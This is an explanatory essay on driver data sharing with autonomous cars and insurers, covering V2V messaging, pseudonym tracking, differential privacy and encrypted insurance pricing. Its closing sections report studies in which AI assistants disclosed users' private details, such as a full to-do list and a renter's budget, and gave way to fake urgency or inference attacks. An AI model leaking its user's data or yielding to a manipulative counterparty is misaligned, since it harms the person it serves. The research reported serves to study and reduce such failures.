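If 10% of vehicles are autonomous and 15% of human drivers share their data, 2.7% of all encounters between two vehicles benefit (2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15). The 2 is there because either vehicle could be the autonomous one. Among the autonomous cars' encounters, 13.5% would involve a driver who shares (0.90 × 0.15), so their operator would see a better result than traffic as a whole.

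In the invented intersection example, accurate information about the driver's song saved an autonomous car 0.16 seconds per encounter if the car could already judge the driver's speed. Averaged over all encounters on the road, the saving is about 0.004 seconds per encounter.

The benefit would grow with the share of autonomous cars until they make up half of traffic, when it would peak at 7.5% of encounters. It would then fall because fewer human drivers remain to predict. Real encounters aren't random because robotaxis concentrate in a few cities, so coverage would be higher there and close to zero elsewhere.

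### Why the first volunteers gain little

Like a telephone, a crash-warning radio is useless to its first buyer because no one else has one. Suppose the radio costs $250 and its value to each driver rises in proportion to the share of other vehicles that have one, from $100 at 10% to $1,000 at 100%. Drivers who consider only their own benefit at the current share won't buy one until 25% of vehicles have it, so the share stays at zero, even though universal adoption would leave everyone $750 better off.

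Privacy concerns raise the threshold. The insurance customers Jin and Vasserman studied disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. If drivers disliked broadcasting their position equally, about 34% of them would have to be broadcasting before anyone joined voluntarily.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radios in all new cars and other light vehicles. The agency believed that without a requirement, a critical mass of vehicles would take "many years to develop, if ever". Buyers would hesitate because the benefit depended on other people's purchases, and they would ignore the protection their own radios gave to everybody else. Cars also stay on the road for many years, so manufacturers would have to install radios for a long time before most customers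 noticed any benefit.

### What the messages contain

Under the proposal, each vehicle would broadcast its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second, over a range of about 300 metres. If buildings hide two cars from each other as they approach a junction, each car's software can use the messages to project both paths and warn its driver if the cars are about to collide.

A car has to verify that each message it receives is genuine, since a fake one could make it react to a vehicle that doesn't exist. Each car therefore signs its messages with a digital certificate. A permanent certificate would work like a number plate that anyone with a radio could read, so the car uses a series of temporary ones, known as pseudonyms. *Context-based Pseudonym Changing Scheme for Vehicular Adhoc Networks* (2016) cites a European standard that advised changing pseudonyms every five minutes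 and an American one that advised a change after 120 seconds or one kilometre, whichever came later.

Under the US proposal, each car would receive 20 certificates a week and use them in random order, for five minutes at a time. An hour of driving a day adds up to 84 five-minute periods a week, so the car would use each certificate about four times. Someone with receivers near the driver's home and office could sometimes detect the same certificate in both places.

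To limit abuse by insiders, the agency planned to split the work of issuing certificates among separate organisations, so that no single one could normally link a certificate to a particular vehicle.

### What the mandate was expected to achieve

NHTSA estimated the benefits of two warnings, one for cars crossing at an intersection and one for drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. The mandate covered only the radios, and the agency assumed manufacturers would add the warning software voluntarily over several years. The table shows its projections.

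| Year of the mandate | Vehicles with a radio | Vehicles with warning software | Intersection encounters covered | Crashes prevented that year | Lives saved that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 5% | 3% | 10,000–14,000 | 23–31 |
| 10 | 56% | 34% | 26% | 107,000–148,000 | 244–332 |
| 15 | 78% | 61% | 58% | 242,000–335,000 | 547–751 |
| 20 | 91% | 81% | 82% | 350,000–488,000 | 789–1,087 |
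| 30 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 425,000–595,000 | 955–1,321 |

The coverage figures fit the rule that both cars need a radio and at least one needs the software. If *r* is the share of cars with a radio and *w* is the share with both a radio and the software, coverage is 2*wr* − *w*². In year 10 that gives 2 × 0.337 × 0.558 − 0.337² = 0.26.

In year 5, more than a quarter of vehicles would have a radio, but the system would prevent only about 2% as many crashes as in year 30. For years, drivers would be paying for radios that rarely help them. The agency put the cost at $135 to $301 per new vehicle and expected total benefits to exceed total costs between 2029 and 2032 if the requirement began in 2021.

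These projections depend heavily on the software. The agency assumed that the warnings would prevent 43–56% of the relevant intersection crashes and 37–63% of the left-turn crashes, estimates it derived partly from computer simulation. It also assumed that nearly every vehicle would eventually have the software, although no rule would require it. The agency considered setting technical standards only for manufacturers that chose to install radios, but rejected this because it doubted that enough would do so.

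### Privacy objections and the withdrawal

A mandate does not let drivers refuse to share. NHTSA had not planned to let them switch the radio off, because a car that wasn't transmitting would be harder for other cars to detect, which would put other people at risk too. But it asked for comments on allowing this, for example for people with particular privacy needs.

The messages would leave out names, number plates and vehicle identification numbers. But others could still collect the messages, and the agency didn't regulate what companies did with those they collected. It admitted this in the privacy notice it drafted for owner's manuals. In earlier comments, General Motors had said the system posed no significant privacy risk, while the EFF had argued that it didn't protect drivers adequately. The agency replied that anyone who wanted to follow a car already had easier methods, such as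 number-plate cameras, phone records or a hidden GPS device.

That reply is reasonable when the concern is a stalker following one person. It is less convincing when companies or governments want to follow everybody, since they could use a network of cheap receivers to record every passing car without choosing a target in advance.

The proposal drew 492 comments, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2023). Most organisations supported a mandate. More than 350 comments came from individuals, most of whom worried about privacy, hacking or the health effects of radio waves. When the agency abandoned the proposal in November 2023, it cited changes in technology and radio regulation, not privacy. The proposal relied on a short-range radio system called DSRC, but some companies had since begun to favour C-V2X, a rival based on mobile phone technology. In 2020 the Federal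 Communications Commission, which manages the US airwaves, also reassigned more than half of the reserved radio band to other uses and told the remaining vehicle systems to move to C-V2X.

### Can someone still follow a car that changes pseudonyms?

As with insurance telematics, someone could link a car's old and new identifiers by their timing and location, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves only about 1.4 metres between messages. Changing identifiers hides the car only if several vehicles close together switch at about the same time or stop transmitting for a while. But a car sends no safety warnings while it isn't transmitting, so the added privacy reduces safety somewhat.

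*Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) describes software that links a car's old pseudonym to its new one. If only one car in an area changes its pseudonym, the software can match the two by elimination. It can also use message contents and road layout to work out which new pseudonym continues which old path.

*A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) points out that a vehicle is normally associated with only one driver, so tracking a car usually means tracking a particular person. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), including a detail as seemingly harmless as the vehicle's size in its messages made it possible to track up to 80% of vehicles even when they changed pseudonyms. The survey also warns that vehicles could upload the messages they receive to a shared database, which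 would allow real-time tracking across a city.

Autonomous cars would be well placed to link a vehicle's pseudonym to its number plate, because their cameras can read the plate while their radios receive the vehicle's messages. An operator with a large fleet could then use the pseudonym to keep tracking the vehicle after it leaves the cameras' view.

### Where deployment stands

In 2026, vehicle-to-vehicle messaging is still far from universal in the United States, Europe and China. The American withdrawal left the decision to manufacturers. In April 2023 the communications regulator granted a waiver that let some of them begin using C-V2X, and in 2024 it adopted permanent rules for the technology. In Europe, Volkswagen launched the eighth-generation Golf in 2019 with short-range radio as standard, though no EU law required it. China has focused more on public infrastructure, and in 2024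 its government selected 20 pilot cities for systems that connect vehicles to roadside equipment and cloud computing.

### What simulations predict

Recent simulations generally find that traffic improves as the share of connected vehicles rises, but their estimates of the share needed vary. Most of them model vehicles that are both connected and autonomous, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from sharing data.

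In *MIXSim* (2026), a simulated intersection took 20.42 minutes to clear after new traffic stopped arriving when all drivers were human, and no more than 3.58 minutes when connected autonomous vehicles made up at least half of traffic. The result depends on the assumption that these vehicles leave shorter gaps, which lets more of them through. It does not show whether real vehicles could safely keep those gaps.

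*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports 9.3% fewer safety violations when 20% of vehicles were connected and autonomous, and 13.0% fewer at 40%. Overall performance stopped improving at about 60%. The safety results are uncertain. At 40%, the 20 simulation runs averaged 4,817 violations with a standard deviation of 1,570, so the standard error is about 351. The 13% reduction is about 720 violations, or roughly two standard errors, before accounting for any random variation in the baseline. The number of vehicles passing through hardly changed at any share, apparently because the intersection was already near capacity.

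The 60% figure also appears in *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (Syed, Rostami and Bogenberger, 2025), a simulation of roads where vehicles don't have to keep to lanes. Major advantages appeared only when at least 60% of vehicles were connected and autonomous. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two simulations modelled very different kinds of traffic.

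Messages between cars may improve safety most when combined with each car's own sensors. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2026) studied emergency braking on a highway. They found that sensors and messages each improved safety, and that combining them improved it further, particularly when messaging spread quickly. Unlike a car's sensors, which protect it from the start, its radio becomes more useful as more cars join.

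High participation can congest the radio channel that all the vehicles share. If 100 cars within range each send ten 256-byte messages a second, the channel has to carry about two megabits a second. *NS3Learn* (2026) simulated traffic with 1% to 100% of cars connected, and a smaller proportion of messages arrived as the traffic became denser. The simulated connected cars normally followed 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, but a fail-safe could increase the gap to 1.4 seconds, or from about 8 to 19 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. Messages could therefore become less reliable in heavy traffic, where shorter gaps would be most useful.

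### When a few cars are enough

A city doesn't need data from every car to set its traffic lights better. *Estimation of jam density and saturation flow at signalized intersections* (2026) uses real satellite-positioning data from a low share of connected vehicles in Tokyo to estimate how tightly cars pack together in a queue and how quickly they cross the stop line once the light turns green.

This works because a connected car's position in a queue also gives information about the cars around it. If a connected car stops 60 metres from the light, the queue is probably at least 60 metres long. Suppose 20 cars arrive during each one-minute cycle of the light and 5% of them are connected. On average, one connected car arrives per cycle, so the city gets about 60 observations an hour. Over 20 weekday mornings, it collects about 1,200 observations for the same hour of the day.

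The same 5% would be of little use for warnings. No connected car would arrive in about 36% of cycles (0.95²⁰ = 0.36), and when one did, its data would not show whether the unconnected car beside it was about to run the red light.

### Volunteers aren't typical drivers

Counting cars in a queue is also fairly safe from volunteer bias, the error that occurs when people who agree to share data differ from those who don't. Careful and reckless drivers move at much the same speed in a traffic jam. Predicting whether a driver will yield is more vulnerable to this bias, because yielding depends on the driver's habits.

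Suppose an autonomous car learns from volunteers that drivers who approach an intersection slowly yield 76% of the time, as in the earlier example. With the same gains and losses, going first saves the car 1.08 seconds on average. But suppose slow drivers who don't volunteer yield only 55% of the time, perhaps because more of them are looking at a phone. Going first against them loses 0.60 seconds on average (0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 5 = −0.60). If 15% of slow drivers are volunteers, a car that goes first against every slow driver loses about 0.35 seconds per encounter on average (0.15 × 1.08 − 0.85 × 0.60), so it would do better to always wait.

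Collecting more data from volunteers wouldn't correct this, because even a million of them would only give the car a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Engineers could give more weight to groups that rarely volunteer, such as young drivers or owners of old cars, but this corrects only for differences they can measure. A young volunteer may still drive more carefully than other young people. Drivers might also switch sharing off on nights when they intend to speed, so the data could misrepresent even the volunteers.

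Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, which shows that people who share data can differ from those who don't. But the customers they studied had a financial reason to volunteer if they drove well. People who share their listening data might differ from other drivers in some other way, or hardly at all.

An autonomous car's cameras can observe whether a driver yields, even if that driver shares no data. An operator can therefore test its predictions on every driver its cars meet, and use all of those drivers to train the part of the system that relies on speed and position. It can train the part that relies on music only on drivers who share their listening data, because it doesn't know what the others were playing.

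### Mandates, payments, defaults or no personal data

A mandate is the most reliable way to get through the early period, when nobody benefits from joining. But it removes choice, and it still takes decades to take full effect because old cars stay on the road. It can also commit the industry to a technology too early. US regulators chose to move away from DSRC less than four years after the proposal to build a national system around it.

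Paying people to take part leaves them free to refuse. In the $250 radio example, the first buyer would need a $250 subsidy, and the subsidy would fall to zero once 25% of vehicles had a radio. In a city with a million drivers, that means paying 250,000 people an average of $125, or about $31 million in total. After that, the radio would be worth buying without a subsidy. If everyone eventually bought one, drivers would gain $750 million. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all drivers value the radio equally and that the warnings work. Paying drivers to share the songs they play would be harder to justify, because the benefit is small and drivers can fake the data.

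Turning sharing on by default could raise participation even faster. If 80% of drivers left it on, both vehicles would transmit in 64% of encounters, compared with about 2% when 15% opt in. Much of that increase would come from people who had never considered whether to share, and their silence wouldn't count as consent under European law.

Cars that predict people without private data don't depend on how many people share it. If 10% of vehicles are autonomous, 18% of encounters are between an autonomous car and a human driver. The autonomous car's sensors can help in nearly all of these, while shared music can help only in the 2.7% of all encounters in which the driver shares it. Sensors can't see a car behind a building, but a position message can reveal it. The case for requiring position messages is therefore much stronger than the case for collecting songs, which only refine a guess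 about a driver the car can usually already see.

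## Can the benefit be had with less personal data?

An autonomous car at an intersection needs a prediction of whether a driver will yield. The song the driver is playing is only evidence about that, so the car doesn't need to receive it. The driver's phone could make the prediction itself and send only the result, or it could add random errors to the signal it sends. Insurers could calculate prices from driving records without being able to read them. These methods all reduce what companies learn, but a car can still use an accurate prediction to make the driver wait.

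### Making the prediction on the driver's phone

Liebman and Stone's music-aware car received a single 1 or 0 for happy or sad music, so sending it a song's title and artist would reveal far more than its software used. The driver's phone could make the prediction itself and send only "likely to yield" or "unlikely to yield". The phone might also predict better than the car, because it could use data the driver would not send to a stranger, such as how they drive to different kinds of music.

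The car's operator would then have no list of songs to store or sell. *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), the European Data Protection Board's summary of its guidelines, recommends the same approach for usage-based insurance. Where possible, the raw data should stay in the car or with an independent telematics company, and the insurer should receive only the final score. That would suit many telematics companies, which according to *Map-aided Dead-reckoning* collect speeds and locations mainly to produce a driver score or risk profile.

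The main difficulty is cheating. A driver could install an app that always sends "unlikely to yield", and the operator couldn't check the prediction because it would never see the evidence. Insurers have the same problem. *SP2UBI* (Aghamirkarimi, Aghamirkarimi and colleagues, 2026) describes an older design called PriPAYD, in which a box in the car calculates the premium from GPS data and digital maps and sends only the premium to the insurer. The driver has physical access to the box and a financial reason to tamper with it, so the box needs expensive protective hardware.

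Even a one-bit prediction can disadvantage the person it describes. In the earlier intersection example, a sad driver yields 80% of the time, so the car goes first and gains 1.40 seconds on average, whether it receives the song or only "likely to yield". If yielding delays the driver by more than 1.75 seconds (1.40 ÷ 0.8), the driver loses more time on average than the car gains. An operator that stored these predictions could also learn over several months that a driver usually gives way, and that record might be more useful to other companies than a list of songs.

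### Adding random errors

*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) describes *randomised response*, a technique from the 1960s that lets people answer a sensitive question without clearly revealing the truth. At the intersection, the driver's phone could send the true mood 46% of the time. The rest of the time, it would flip a virtual coin to choose between "happy" and "sad". The coin would be right half the time, so the phone would send the true mood 73% of the time overall (0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 2). If the car received "sad", that wouldn't prove the driver was sad.

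*Differential privacy* measures how much protection this gives. For any message the phone might send, it requires that:

chance of the message given one mood ≤ e^ε × chance of the same message given the other mood

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more privacy, and when ε is zero the message reveals nothing. Randomised response meets the requirement if the phone reports the truth with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 73% when ε is 1.

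When the car receives "sad" at this setting, the driver yields with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.69. Going first then gains about 0.54 seconds on average. The car receives "sad" in half of its encounters and waits in the others, so its average gain is 0.27 seconds per encounter, compared with 0.70 without noise.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε. The last column shows only what the message adds when the car can already judge the driver's mood from their approach speed with 90% accuracy.

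| ε | True mood reported | Average gain if the car can't judge speed | Extra gain if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.10 seconds | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 seconds | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.51 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 0.62 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| No noise | 100% | 0.70 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

For a car that can estimate speed, the phone's message has no effect until ε reaches about 1.95, at which point the message is correct 87.5% of the time.

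Noise also changes who has to wait. When ε is 1, the car that can't judge speed goes first against 73% of sad drivers and 27% of happy ones. Sad drivers are better off than under accurate reporting, but some happy drivers face a car that pulls out because it received the wrong mood report.

Differential privacy works much better for learning about large groups. Suppose a city wants to know what share of 10,000 drivers are sad, and each phone reports its driver's mood once, with ε set to 1. The city knows how often phones send the wrong mood, so it can correct the total. The remaining errors largely cancel out, and the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. *Randomize the Future* (2021) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used this kind of privacy protection on people's devices. But an autonomous car has to predict an individual driver, and differential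 privacy limits that kind of prediction.

### Why repeated messages weaken the protection

In the worst case, privacy loss adds up with every message. Ten messages with an ε of 1 can reveal as much as one message with an ε of 10, and with an ε of 10 the phone would report the truth more than 99.99% of the time.

Suppose one company's cars meet the same sad driver several times in an afternoon, and the driver's phone adds new random errors to its report each time. If the company guesses the mood it received most often, it will be right 93% of the time after nine encounters and 99% of the time after 21. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) calls this an averaging attack.

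The phone can resist the attack by reusing its answers. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a Google system that does this. The phone would randomly choose one answer to send whenever the driver is happy and one for whenever they are sad, then keep both. Further encounters in the same mood would reveal nothing new. But with ε set to 1, the two answers would be identical for 39% of drivers, so their messages would never help the car. For everyone else, a change of answer would prove that their mood had changed, and the company could be 88% sure which mood was which. RAPPOR partly hides such changes by adding new random errors each time it sends the stored answer.

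A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states the value of ε and how the privacy loss adds up. NIST, the US standards institute, says a lack of standards makes the technique harder to use effectively. Its example is a software vendor promising that nobody could ever be re-identified. In March 2025 it published final guidance on assessing such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

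### Pricing insurance without seeing the trips

An insurer can wait until the end of the month for an accurate score, so it can use methods that would be too slow for a car at an intersection. One is *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Someone who has encrypted versions of 3 and 4 can produce an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. Only a person with the key can read the result.

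Aghamirkarimi and colleagues use this method in SP2UBI. Each day, a unit in the car calculates the number of hard stops, the number of times the car exceeded 80 miles an hour, the distance driven, the time spent driving between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and the average speed. It doesn't send the time of each hard stop, because such details can reveal a route. The researchers cite a study that reconstructed about 92% of drivers' main routes from brake signals.

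The unit encrypts the day's figures and sends them through a roadside radio station to a telematics company. The company applies the insurer's pricing formula to the encrypted figures, producing an encrypted risk score for each day. At the end of the month, the company shuffles the scores and sends them to the insurer, which decrypts them.

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The unit in the car | All the driving data |
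| The roadside station | A customer's car passing at a certain time and speed, but not whose it is |
| The telematics company | Encrypted figures and scores |
| The insurer | The customer's identity and about 30 daily scores in random order |

The roadside station also checks for tampering. It measures speed from the Doppler shift of the car's radio signal (the change in frequency caused by motion) and compares it with the encrypted reading from the car's sensor. The insurer learns only the difference between the two speeds.

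This protection depends on the companies not working together. The insurer holds the key to both the scores and the daily figures, so it could read the daily figures if the telematics company handed them over. Aghamirkarimi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the insurer would still get only daily totals, without times or places. That seems too optimistic, because each message reaches the roadside station at a known place and time. If whoever runs the station also cooperated, the insurer could learn one place the car had been each day.

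Shuffling the daily scores has a limit too. The researchers calculate that the insurer has almost no chance of guessing the order of 30 scores, but they assume it has no outside information. An insurer that knew a customer had a long drive on the day of an accident might recognise that day's score.

The system needs little computing power. One complete round took 41.2 milliseconds on a laptop. The car's share of the work took about 26 milliseconds with the fastest settings, so even a processor 100 times slower would need less than three seconds a day. The car would send about 168 kilobytes daily. Equipment is the larger obstacle, because the design needs suitable roadside stations and a secure unit in every car. The researchers tested a prototype whose pricing formula they built from a dataset of 100,000 insurance policies, but they didn't try the system in moving vehicles.

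SP2UBI would protect drivers from an insurer that wanted to study their trips and from a thief who broke into the telematics company, but it wouldn't make the price fairer. A nurse who drives home after a night shift would still get a worse score. The system also deliberately keeps the pricing formula secret, so the nurse might never find out why.

*Federated learning* reduces data collection at an earlier stage, when a company trains its prediction software. Each phone trains a copy of the software on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the software, which the company combines. Liebman and Stone's music-aware network has about 1,500 adjustable numbers, so a phone would send changes to those numbers instead of a log of songs and crossings. These changes can still reveal something about the underlying data, though adding noise helps because the company combines many people's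 changes. Once the software is trained, the car still needs a signal from the driver at the intersection, which federated learning doesn't protect.

### Can an AI assistant keep a secret?

Some people already let AI assistants read their email, calendars and documents and send messages for them. Such an assistant could also decide what to tell an autonomous car or an insurer, but it would need to judge what each recipient should know. Researchers test this skill using Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, which holds that whether sharing is appropriate depends on who receives the information, what it is about and the conditions under which they receive it. For example, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a postal address may be appropriate to share for a delivery but not for a product-support request.

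In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 AI agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague an update. The agents could see both information they needed to share and information they should have left out. On average, they disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 13.7% and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 98.3%. Gemini was also the best at including the information each task required, so choosing an assistant for its competence wouldn't protect the user's privacy.

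In one test, which involved no attempt to trick Claude, a user asked it to tell Nora which items remained on a to-do list. Claude sent her all 12, including entries about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner.

Goel and Gurevych told three agents to identify the recipient, and what would be appropriate to share with them, before writing anything. Among the tasks the agents attempted, inappropriate disclosure fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of tasks in which the agents included the required information also rose, from 63.2% to 86.3%. Using a separate AI model to remove private details from finished messages worked less well, because it also removed much of the necessary information.

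In *AgentCIScope*, a later test that included newer models, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 combinations of models and agent software 936 tasks. They found inappropriate disclosure in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks, depending on the combination. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest rate, but the same model's rate rose to 43.6% with different agent software.

These figures overstate how often assistants disclose too much in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for tasks likely to cause problems, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already disclosed something it shouldn't have. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the percentages.

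On average, the agents in AgentCIScope disclosed 84.7% of the personal preferences they should have protected, compared with 17.1% of credit card details. They seem to recognise card numbers as sensitive more easily than preferences, so an assistant might protect a driver's bank details but disclose what the driver listens to.

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 disclosed something inappropriate in 32.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and at least once in 46.0% of tasks over five attempts. If every attempt had carried an independent 32.5% risk, the five-attempt figure would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, so testing could find many of them before release. But an assistant that dealt with cars at every intersection would have many chances to make the remaining mistakes.

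### When the other side wants the information

The to-do list failure happened without any pressure from the recipient. An autonomous car's operator or an insurer might have a financial reason to seek more information than the assistant should disclose.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants against a counterpart with competing interests. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget, which a landlord could use to ask for a higher rent. In other tests, it changed its financial advice in response to fake endorsements and false urgency. An assistant with the same weakness might let a car go first if the car's software falsely reported an emergency.

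Huang and colleagues then trained smaller models to protect their users better. After each reply, a second AI model tried to work out the user's private information from the conversation. The assistant's reward was:

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

The subtraction discourages disclosure, while the first term stops the assistant from refusing to help. Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. But the second model didn't learn new tactics during training, so a company that kept improving its questions might still get more information from the assistant.

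An assistant can also reveal information without stating it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks another person's assistant for a restaurant suggestion and doesn't mention diet. If the assistant favours vegetarian restaurants, and later chooses vegetarian catering as well, its user is probably vegetarian. The researchers automated this kind of questioning, and their method scored more than six times as high as the best competing attack on a combined measure of private information recovered. Filtering the assistant's answers still left much of the information exposed, and stronger controls made the assistant less useful.

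An operator could do something similar at intersections by varying how assertively its cars approach and recording when the driver's assistant gives way. The operator could then learn the driver's habits even if the assistant never disclosed which songs the driver plays.

The simplest protection is to give the assistant less data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that this can be impractical because useful and private information are often mixed, as in a single email. They are much easier to separate at an intersection. A small program that can read only the current song and send only one bit doesn't need the driver's email and can't disclose it.

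### Rules that don't depend on consent

Technical measures control which data leaves the phone or car, and the law can restrict what happens to it afterwards, regardless of what the driver agreed to.

A short retention period prevents companies from building a history. If an operator deleted each song or prediction after the crossing, it couldn't average repeated messages or learn that a driver usually yields. The European Data Protection Board applies a related principle to stolen cars, under which a tracking company may receive a car's location once the owner has reported the theft, but may not collect it continuously beforehand. Deletion wouldn't help the driver during the crossing itself, because the car would already have used the signal.

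Insurers have a reasonable objection to very short retention. In its response to the Board's draft guidelines, the Association of British Insurers (ABI, 2020) noted that questions can arise later about how an insurer handled a claim or complaint. The German insurers' association (GDV, 2020) objected to "excessive requirements" for data minimisation. SP2UBI offers a partial answer by keeping the original data in the car's unit until the end of the billing period. In a dispute, the driver can reveal that data and prove that it matches what the insurer received. A longer period would allow for later complaints, but the car would hold more data that a thief, a later owner or a court could obtain.

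Limits on how data is used, such as California's ban on using driving data to set premiums, address harms from later decisions. A rule that let autonomous cars use a song only to predict the crossing would protect the driver from advertisers and insurers, but the cars could still use that prediction to make the driver wait.

Laws like these work only if companies obey them or regulators can detect violations. General Motors allegedly sold driving data for about four years before the public found out. On-device prediction reduces this risk because a company can't sell data it never received. But a software update could change what the device sends, so someone independent would still have to inspect it.

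A *duty of loyalty* would go further by requiring whoever holds the data to act in the person's interest. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating some technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with obligations similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Such a duty could forbid a streaming service from choosing songs to make a driver spend more, even if its terms allowed it. Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that companies can be loyal to users while earning money for shareholders from users' data.

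In the intersection example, the car uses other drivers' moods to save time, but it saves time only by going ahead of sad drivers. An operator with a duty of loyalty to those drivers couldn't do this unless they were willing to wait, perhaps in return for payment. The operator would also have a duty to its own passengers, who want to arrive sooner.

The duty would be easier to apply to the driver's own assistant, which serves only one person. A loyal assistant wouldn't send "likely to yield" for a driver who was in a hurry. But unravelling could still leave only the sad drivers silent. Other cars would then treat silence as a signal to go first, even though every assistant had been loyal to its own driver.
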